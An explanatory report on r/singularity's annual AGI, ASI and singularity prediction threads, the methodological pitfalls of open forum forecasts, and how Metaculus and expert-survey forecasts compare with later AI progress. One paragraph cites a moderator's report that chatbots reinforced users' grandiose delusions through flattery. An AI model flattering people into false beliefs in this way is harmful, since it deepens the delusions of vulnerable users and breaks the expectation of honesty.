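# kevinmise and r/singularity's annual "Singularity Predictions" threads

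## How the annual threads work and what is known of kevinmise's predictions

In the annual "Singularity Predictions" threads on r/singularity, a Reddit forum, users post the dates when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the technological singularity. AGI is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary a good deal. ASI is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The singularity is a point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee, and people who use the word usually expect it to follow from ASI.

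The Reddit user kevinmise is presumably a moderator of r/singularity who runs the threads each year. No independent source confirms this or the outline of the threads above. The threads themselves were not read for this report, so the exact wording of the prompts, the number of replies and any tally of the predicted dates are unknown.

Searches for the handle found no article, interview or post that gives kevinmise's predicted dates for AGI, ASI or the singularity, so this report does not include them.

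### The forum and its moderators

Reddit consists of user-made boards called subreddits, each with its own subject. r/singularity covers the technological singularity and related topics such as AI and human enhancement. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a directory entry, puts its membership at roughly 4.0 million in late 2026, and Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, an undated page from a company that sells Reddit alerts, puts it at 3,809,357. Joining takes one click, so membership is a poor guide to how many people read the board in a given week, and an even poorer guide to how many reply to a thread.

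About 97% of the arrivals listed by The Hive Index came after 2021. Its yearly figures show 42,000 people joining in 2021, 1.6 million in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024 and 342,000 in 2025. The list has no entry for 2022, but the 2023 figure may well include that year's arrivals, because the other years already add up to slightly more than the total membership. The forum had about 130,000 members for a thread opened at the end of 2021, and more than 1.7 million for one opened two years later.

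Some enthusiasts have also started their own communities. Latin Times (2025) describes the subreddit r/accelerate as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to r/singularity and r/futurology, which it counts among the "more skeptical tech forums". The description is a single sentence in a news story on another subject, and the story doesn't say when r/accelerate was founded or how many people moved there. Another sign of the same discontent is a 125-member community, listed by Notifier as similar to r/singularity, that presents itself as an alternative to it and bars "decels", meaning people who want AI development to slow down. If the keenest members now make their forecasts elsewhere, the typical date predicted on r/singularity could become later without anybody having changed their mind. But people can belong to both boards, and there is no evidence on how large the effect would be.

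Moderators run each subreddit and can remove posts and ban users. They are unpaid volunteers, separate from the administrators who look after the whole site, according to the Reddit article on EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia. In 2025, the moderators of r/accelerate announced that they had quietly banned over 100 users who believed that they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. One of the moderators blamed chatbots for reinforcing such beliefs with flattery. The bans excluded this type of respondent from later discussions on that board, including any about predicted dates.

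If the description of kevinmise is right, kevinmise both writes the prediction thread's question and has a say in which answers stay up. There is no evidence on how kevinmise has used either form of influence.

### What the three dates refer to

The usual order of AGI, then ASI, then the singularity depends on an argument about self-improvement. An AI as good as its makers at AI research can help design a successor that is better at it, which can do the same in turn, and so on. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) presents the standard picture, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In this picture, machine intelligence rises until it rivals human intelligence and then, at a moment known as the takeoff, far surpasses it.

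The time from AGI to ASI depends on whether each step is easier or harder than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of ability after AGI takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the previous one, all the doublings together (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) never take more than two years. If each takes a tenth longer, ten doublings take about sixteen years. Someone who has the first model in mind will expect ASI right after AGI, while someone who has the second may expect it decades later or decline to give a date.

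The slower view has respectable grounds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised in 2016: it is unclear how to measure intelligence, so claims about its rapid growth are hard to pin down; human-level ability may be no special threshold; and self-improvement may run into diminishing returns or a physical limit. The review still treats it as a distinct possibility that AGI will arrive within a few decades, with superhuman AI soon after. It traces the word "singularity" to a remark by John von Neumann and uses it loosely to mean a point where our models break down.

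There are alternatives even to that loose sense. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, defines the singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence, then asks whether people mean a singularity that comes from AI or one that comes from amplifying human intelligence. The distinction matters on r/singularity, which covers human enhancement as well as AI, because a user who expects the singularity to come from brain implants and one who expects it to come from software could predict the same year but mean different events.

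AGI causes the most trouble of the three because people set such different standards for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, bases its timelines on "Exceptional AGI," a demanding level at which a system matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. By contrast, a commenter on *quick polls on ai timelines*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, says some people already call OpenAI's o3 model AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites some researchers who see "sparks" of AGI in existing systems and others who hold that current methods can never produce it.

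Different definitions of AGI can make identical forecasts look different. For example, two hypothetical users both expect an AI that can do most of an ordinary office worker's tasks in 2028, an AI that meets the 99th-percentile bar in 2034, and ASI in 2036. The first user calls the 2028 system AGI and writes "AGI 2028, ASI 2036". The second saves the word for the 2034 system and writes "AGI 2034, ASI 2036". Someone reading the thread would think they disagree by six years about AGI, and also about takeoff, since the gap between AGI and ASI is eight years in the first reply and two in the second.

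Two users can also both write "2034" and expect very different worlds. Differences in definition can have a large effect in professional surveys too. In the expert survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites, the median forecast (the middle answer when all are ranked in order) is 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", which requires economic deployment as well as capability.

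### What an open thread does to a forecast

The points below are reasoning about a format, the open comment thread that asks for dates. They are not findings about the r/singularity threads.

Small choices in the opening prompt affect the answers. "When will AGI arrive?" assumes that it will. Asking for three dates can lead people who have a view on only one to fill in the other two. If the prompt defines AGI, the two users in the example can at least discover that they agree, instead of each using their own definition.

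Members also choose whether to reply, and those who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to do so. Suppose a thousand members see the thread, half of whom expect AGI within ten years and half later. If 4% of the first half reply and 1% of the second, the thread has twenty early dates and five late ones, so an evenly divided readership looks four to one in favour of early AGI. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, similarly says that people who make notable near-term public predictions are more likely to be the ones who expect impressive AI soon.

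Self-selection makes the threads harder to compare between years because the kind of people who answer probably changed as r/singularity grew. This could produce a composition effect, in which the group's median changes because different people answer, even if nobody revises their prediction. Interest in forecasting can also change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a different AI subreddit, found that posts predicting future developments or capabilities fell from 5.6% of the total early in the period to 1.7% late in it. If something similar happened on r/singularity, a prediction thread there would draw on a shrinking and perhaps unusual part of the membership.

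Users answer in free text. The advantage over a numeric poll is that they can say what AGI means to them and why they chose a year, but free text also makes the answers hard to count. Someone tallying them could record "2027 to 2030" as either end or the middle, and "by 2030" might mean an even chance or near certainty. Two careful people could therefore get different medians from the same thread.

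Most replies to a request for dates will presumably be single dates with no probabilities for other dates, which makes them ambiguous. A user might think 2030 is the most likely year for AGI, with a 20% chance, and give all the earlier years a combined 15%. That user may well write "2030", yet they see only a 35% chance of AGI by the end of that year. If they spread the remaining probability at 4% a year, they reach even odds in 2034. Another user who writes "2030" may mean even odds by 2030. Some people also have a firm view that no single year can express. The commenter on *quick polls on ai timelines* professed to have no idea how to choose a median year for AGI, but put the chance of it by 2035 below one in 10,000. A tally of the dates in a thread would either leave out such an answer or be distorted by it.

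Replies are also not independent. Anyone who scrolls before typing sees what others have said, and if the opening post includes its writer's own dates, everyone sees those first. This can make the average of the replies much less precise than their number suggests. If every pair of n estimates has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With 500 replies and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is about five. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation in these threads. Adding more replies also won't correct an error that all of them share.

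Votes make this worse, because comments that Reddit members vote up tend to rise. A comment may collect votes because readers agree with its date, because it is funny, or because it was posted early and has had longer to collect them. The people who vote give no date of their own. The dates in the top twenty comments may therefore differ from the crowd's median, which skews the view of both visitors and latecomers about to post a forecast. Moderators can reduce this effect with Reddit's contest mode, which shows comments in random order and hides their scores.

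Finally, an ordinary thread has no resolution criteria, meaning rules fixed in advance that decide whether a forecast came true. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus write them into each question. *2025 in AI predictions* argues that this sort of precision matters more as "AGI" becomes a less useful term, and it favors collecting specific claims about the near future, which are quicker to check. A bet would provide some of that precision, because both sides have to agree on what counts before they put money down. Without such criteria, a user who wrote "AGI 2025" can point to the people who called o3 AGI and claim to have been right, while a critic with the 99th-percentile bar in mind can call the same prediction wrong.

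## How AI forecasts moved around the release of ChatGPT

No independent tally of the dates in r/singularity's annual threads has been found, so there are no figures for how far they shifted after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Forecasts by other groups are better documented. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of a weak form of AGI came forward by more than 16 years in about a year, though much of the movement on the site probably came before ChatGPT. AI researchers brought their date forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023.

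### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution rather than a single year, so readers don't have to guess what a bare "2030" means. The site shows the median of the combined forecast and its quartiles, the dates by which the event has a 25% and a 75% chance of happening. Forecasts can also include probability beyond the end of the scale. In February 2025, the combined forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put 1.7% of the probability after 2199.

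The AGI questions also have resolution criteria. For Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a system must pass a Turing test by convincing human judges in conversation that it is human, do well on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, score about 600 on the math section of the SAT from pictures of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The Decoder noted in 2023 that one system must have all of these skills and be able to explain how it works. The stronger question has a harder conversation test. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on another prediction site, the test lasts two hours, judges are told to ask difficult questions, and participants can send images and audio as well as text.

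Because the question uses a precise list of criteria, the forecast is about when that list will be met and only indirectly about AGI. The date depends on the slowest item, and on someone running the tests and announcing the result. A company might have a system that most people would call AGI but no interest in testing it on an old Atari game. A system could also meet every criterion for weak AGI and still be hopeless at an ordinary office job.

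In 2023, a user of LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, plotted how Metaculus's predicted date for strong AGI had changed and drew a straight line through the points. The date was moving earlier by about 5.5 years per calendar year. Since the present also advances by one year, the remaining wait was shrinking by about 6.5 years annually, and at that rate a 13-year wait would end in two years. On the user's line, the predicted date and the current date met on 9 October 2025. A fresh download of the data had already moved that date by four months.

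Another participant objected that the points formed an upside-down V. The predicted dates had drifted later during 2021, then moved sharply earlier from around December of that year. When the first user kept only the forecasts from 2022 on, the trend line moved 16 years earlier per year. At that rate, a 13-year wait would end in about nine months, which put the arrival of AGI on 31 October 2023. Both predicted dates passed, and in mid-2026 the stronger question was still open, with a median forecast of November 2030.

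The choice of window can greatly change a slope like this. Suppose forecasters change their minds once, moving their date 12 years earlier overnight, and then leave it there. An ordinary least-squares line through three years of data, with the drop in the middle, slopes down at six years per year, while a line through only the middle year and a half slopes down at 12 years per year. Neither slope predicts what the forecasters will do next. One reader of the LessWrong plot interpreted the real data similarly, as a steep update in early 2022 with little movement afterward. Extrapolating any steady fall in a forecast is also a problem because people who expected their date to be five years earlier by next year would already have a reason to move it.

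It isn't clear what caused the turn. The participants couldn't identify an obvious event in December 2021, and the new models they considered, such as Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, came out some months later. One suggested that people had begun to notice chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Another thought the data were too noisy to date the break to a single month. But even a break in the spring of 2022 would have come well before ChatGPT. People who read AI research had seen much of what was coming, whereas many of those who joined r/singularity in 2023 may have first become interested because of ChatGPT. If so, the forum's predictions could have shifted after Metaculus's did.

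The Decoder's 2023 report gives the largest recorded drop in the forecast for the weaker question, from October 2042 to January 2026. It includes only two forecasts, made about a year apart, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came before ChatGPT. The table adds later figures from Metaculus. The middle half is the period between the lower and upper quartiles.

| Question | When | Median | Middle half |
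|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About a year before The Decoder's report | October 2042 | |
| Weakly general AI | 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Weakly general AI | January 2025 | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 |
| Weakly general AI | Mid-2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| General AI | February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
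| General AI | Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both medians were a little later in mid-2026 than in early 2025. The bigger change was on the stronger question, where the range covering the middle half of forecasts shrank from nearly 16 years to about eight and a half. Newcomers may explain some of this narrowing, since the number of forecasters on that question rose from 1,437 to about 1,900.

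Metaculus also has a question on how long it will take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The median is 28 months, with quartiles of about eight months and nearly ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the general AI that should precede it. This doesn't necessarily mean that any individual forecaster expects superintelligence first. Only 357 people answered the question about the gap, and medians don't add up the way one person's dates do. For the same reason, subtracting a thread's median AGI date from its median ASI date may not show how fast a takeoff the forum expects.

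### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It recruits them very differently from an open thread. According to its *FAQ*, the project writes to every author it can reach from leading AI publication venues, pays people to respond, and keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Researchers therefore get the same email and the same offer of money however much they think about AGI. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people in 2023 and heard back from 2,778, a response rate it puts at 15%.

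The main date in these surveys is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents give probabilities for three set years, while others give years for three set probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, then combines the curves into one. Both steps involve judgment, because many curves fit the same three points and there are several ways to combine them. The published date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median of the respondents' own 50% years.

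In 2016, a survey of 352 respondents gave a forecast date of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave a preliminary date of 2059 in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and the final date from the 738 respondents was 2060. AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a date of 2047. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the 2023 results as based on 1,714 answers about HLMI. The forecast date moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

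ChatGPT and its successor model GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys and are the natural explanation for the 13-year shift. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also reports at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch and fine-tune a large language model by itself. Someone who had just spent a few months with a chatbot could easily picture those skills. But AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023, up from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022, so some of the shift could come from the different mix of respondents.

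In an invented example, five people predict AGI in 2025, 2027, 2029, 2030 and 2045. The mean is 2031.2 and the median is 2029. The 2045 answer raises the mean, and if that person had answered 2100 instead, the mean would be 2042.2 but the median would still be 2029. The median can also include an answer of "never", which is ranked after every date. A year later, the same five people repeat their answers, and four newcomers answer 2026, 2026, 2027 and 2027. The median is now 2027, two years earlier than before, although nobody changed their mind. The mean has also fallen, to about 2029.1.

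Most of the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys is probably a real change of opinion, because the added venues would have to differ a lot from the old ones to produce it by themselves. AI Impacts got similar answers about existential risk after adding the venues, which is mildly reassuring, though the expansion could still have affected the dates. AI Impacts also found that researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely than average to respond and tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a date before 2047.

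The subtitle of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes the words "sooner than we thought". This wording suggests that forecasts moved earlier again but doesn't show by how much.

Surveying the same people again is the best way to tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that included some respondents from a 2016 survey, apparently the first time this had been done in AI forecasting. The 2019 group as a whole expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 researchers had, including AI that could assemble any LEGO set or compose a Top-40 song. Researchers were already growing more optimistic about particular abilities three years before ChatGPT, while their predicted date for HLMI hardly changed.

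The Forecasting Research Institute regularly makes such comparisons with a newer panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 264 of them answered a question again from the previous summer about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The rise was modest, and 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Of the rest, 15% of the panelists went up and 11% went down.

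The panel's AGI dates are much later than those on Metaculus. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert with exactly the median views would therefore put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds only in the late 2050s. Unusually, the question resolves when more than half of the panel agree that AGI has arrived.

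Small teams that publish under their own names are easier still to follow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose access to it. Previously, even the most bullish member of the team had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Readers can check that estimate and decide how much it should change a forecast, which is rarely possible when a crowd's median shifts.

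### Forum polls and newcomers to Reddit

The polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, are a closer match to r/singularity. Anyone on the site could choose to vote. The polls had closed by late December 2025, with medians of 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity, according to *quick polls on ai timelines*. The organizer did not publish the number of voters with these medians, and suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines than the forum as a whole.

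The polls avoided some of the problems with free-text replies by making voters pick from 21 options, from 2026 to "never", and asking for the year at which they saw even odds. But the options were coarse, jumping from 2032 to 2035, 2037 and then 2040, and the singularity median of 2038.5 is just the midpoint between 2037 and 2040. The organizer estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 if voters could have chosen any year. The software also caused some confusion by displaying one person's vote for 2029 as "70% 2026".

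A third poll asked when the world would get "crazy", for instance through mass unemployment or widespread political unrest. The median answer was about a year after the median for AGI, but when the organizer compared each person's own answers, the typical gap was about three years. This is the same problem with subtracting medians, but here its effect was measured. Anyone with the individual replies to an annual thread could make the same comparison for AGI, ASI and the singularity.

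For comparison, the organizer cited a 2023 LessWrong survey with medians of 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity. LessWrong users answered about two years before the Effective Altruism Forum voters, yet they expected AGI five years sooner and the singularity slightly later. Differences between groups can be larger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose respondents it likens to junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The wording of the questions and the timing of the surveys may account for some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from differences between the respondents.

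There is little evidence about who was posting on r/singularity after ChatGPT's release. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) used keywords to collect 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits, posted between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. A fifth of them, 6,797 comments by 2,674 people, came from r/singularity, more than from any other subreddit. The forum then had about 955,000 members, so these commenters made up roughly 0.3% of the membership. They averaged 2.5 comments each, compared with 1.3 on r/technology. Because the collection begins on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, it can't show how many of the 2,674 had been there before. Testing whether newcomers changed the forum's predicted dates would require identifying the users who answered both the thread before ChatGPT and the one after it, along with the years they gave each time.

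## How earlier forecasts compare with later AI progress

Scoring a forecast requires a dated claim, a definition of the event and resolution criteria. A thread entry such as "AGI 2025" (an invented example) has only the dated claim, so judges who define AGI differently could fairly disagree about whether it was right.

A version that could be scored might read: "By 31 December 2025, an AI system on sale to the public will complete at least 180 of 200 office tasks, chosen in advance from 20 occupations, without human help and to a standard that two out of three experienced workers accept. I give this a 30% chance. If nobody runs the test by 31 March 2026, the forecast is void." This is less appealing to post, and many people would deny that passing the test amounts to AGI. A real prediction by the programmer Victor Taelin has the same trade-off. Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on AGI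 by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin does. This definition is fairly easy to check, but it describes a theorem prover more than a general intelligence.

A forecast that includes a number can still be hard to judge. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by the LessWrong user jessicata, marked this false and rejected lines of code as the measure, since a simple script can produce any number of them. A commenter thought lines were a fairly natural reading, and guessed that Amodei had meant economically useful code.

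The probability in the rewritten entry allows a judge to give partial credit. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 30% forecast scores 0.09 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it helps to make several predictions at once. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities are accurate, AI should do roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

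### Forecasts that were too low

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most had predicted slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months took six to 18 months. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now thinks the article underestimated the rate of progress.

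The table compares some of these forecasts with results from the survey Epoch AI analyzed, in which 421 junior AI professionals made predictions about 2025. The METR time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete with a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Survey median | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
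| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | Survey median | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Survey median | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
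| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Survey median | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in December 2024, AI solved 2% of them, and according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the feeling was that AI would stay below 5% for years. Todd's 32% forecast, made after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, was more bullish than most. But the people in Epoch AI's analysis had already predicted a higher score for a date one year earlier, and were almost exactly right.

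Todd blames part of the error on assuming that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can allow for this by projecting the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. Between 2% and 40% the odds grew about 33-fold in a year. Another nine months at that pace gives a score of 90% in September 2026, close to the real 94%, while a straight line gives 69%. The odds are a better scale, but the forecast still depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% within weeks of the launch, and the same method gives only 54% when it starts from that score.

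The record is less one-sided outside benchmarks and company revenue. Todd and most forecasters expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Outcomes fell within the stated ranges for three of Todd's formal forecasts, and the two that missed were much too slow. A median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

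### The mathematics forecast

The largest forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. Todd reports that the median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a long-unsolved problem of this stature in about 2054.

Twenty-one months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis,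 which human experts had worked through. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, a statement about how prime numbers are spread out and another of the Millennium problems, followed on 20 November. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced that proof, which is some 17 million lines of code, and two Lean organizations endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

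A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. A researcher who gave the problem the same chance of being solved in each year it remained open, with even odds by the end of 2054, would have put the chance of a solution within 21 months at about 4%. The forecast's error could be bad luck, but together with the benchmark results it looks much more like a mistaken view of AI's abilities.

Other forecasters were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel that Todd joined, reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%.

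The resolution criteria still affect who gets credit. AI Impacts asks when a task will be "feasible", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines as one of the best-resourced labs being able to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The September proof easily meets that standard. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Alpöge guided the search that led to the Riemann proof, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced OpenAI's result together. A strict judge could accept both proofs as correct and still leave the Metaculus question open.

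### Why a review of 2025 found the opposite

jessicata found that evaluated predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI progress. Of the eleven predictions with a grade, eight expected too much. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another person expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test made of expert-level questions, when the best score was around 37%. Some misses were narrow. A prediction that an open model would match o3 by the third quarter of 2025 came true, more or less, in the fourth. The one clear underestimate was jessicata's own, about a word puzzle that turned out to be within AI's reach.

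The two reviews cover different periods. jessicata graded only predictions due by the end of 2025, while Todd could count the first nine months of 2026, when the FrontierMath score more than doubled and the Navier–Stokes problem was solved. A forecast that is too early for one deadline can look good at the next. Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium problem in 2025. That scores 0.36, since no model did. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, which scores 0.86. If both had answered both questions, Todd would have scored better for 2025 and McLau for 2027. McLau's view implied at least 60% by December 2027, for a score of 0.16 or better, and Todd's implied no more than 7% for 2025, for a score of 0.005 or better.

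The two reviews also cover different people. Todd's comparison relies largely on panels and surveys, where everyone answers the same question and dull answers count as much as exciting ones. jessicata collects predictions from posts and interviews, many of them by founders and AI enthusiasts, and calls the result a convenience sample. Todd also found company leaders too optimistic, so the reviews roughly agree about that group.

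Striking claims are also easier to notice and save. When a reader complained that the first review in the series, *2023 in AI predictions*, was full of short timelines, its author, jessicata, replied that long ones seemed like the default and perhaps didn't stick out. People who expect nothing dramatic next year seldom publish a dated prediction saying so. Gary Marcus was an exception. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and jessicata marked the prediction correct. A list with more predictions like his would show less overestimation.

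### How experts' earlier forecasts held up

Expert surveys have varied in accuracy. In his 2023 *Asterisk* article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander reviewed the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, which asked about 32 specific milestones. The 2016 group did very well. Their predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and they correctly predicted that AI would write its first decent high-school history essay in 2023. Only one result fell outside their 90% range: AI had not yet beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

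The 2022 group had six more years of evidence and did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates, and none arrived on time or late. AI had already reached some of them when the survey ran. For example, a poker program had beaten top players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected those to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to succeed at the tasks also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

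Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a respectable-sounding distance from the present. The extreme case is Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. One test for this habit is to compare how far a predicted date has moved with how much time has passed. Over the six years between the two surveys, a date would stay the same if forecasters kept to their view of when the milestone would arrive, and would move six years later if they always chose the same distance. The typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between these cases. Some dates in mathematics moved much earlier. The date for proving theorems fit for top journals went from 2066 to 2037, which was still too late.

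The pattern is stronger for the Millennium question. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts' respondents put a solution 27 years away, in about 2050. In December 2024, the forecast was about 2054, or 30 years away. The two figures may combine people's answers differently, so the three-year increase may not be real. But the forecast date didn't get closer, even though AI improved a great deal in that time.

### Early dates: foresight or habit?

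People who have been naming early dates for years can fairly point to all this. Many of them expected rapid progress while the typical expert put a major mathematical breakthrough in the 2050s. Some of their detailed forecasts have also held up. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, looked extreme to many readers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the growth of METR's time horizon at between 0.66 and 1.04 times the scenario's pace. The figure depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the original graph contained an error. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that if METR's latest estimate is right, AI's speed-up of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. They helped write the scenario, so they aren't neutral judges.

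Or the enthusiasts may always name early dates. Someone who says "three years" every year will eventually be right if AGI comes at all. Expecting AGI soon also seems to have little to do with forecasting the next year well. In the survey Epoch AI analyzed, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

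Without documented dates, nobody can say which description fits kevinmise or the users of r/singularity's annual threads. A useful record would give every reply's wording and date, and link each account's replies across years. Suppose one user writes "AGI 2024" in 2021, "AGI 2025" in 2022, "AGI 2026" in 2023 and "AGI 2027" in 2024, while another writes "AGI 2027" all four times. Their replies in the 2024 thread are identical, and only the full record shows that the first user predicted AGI three years ahead each time.

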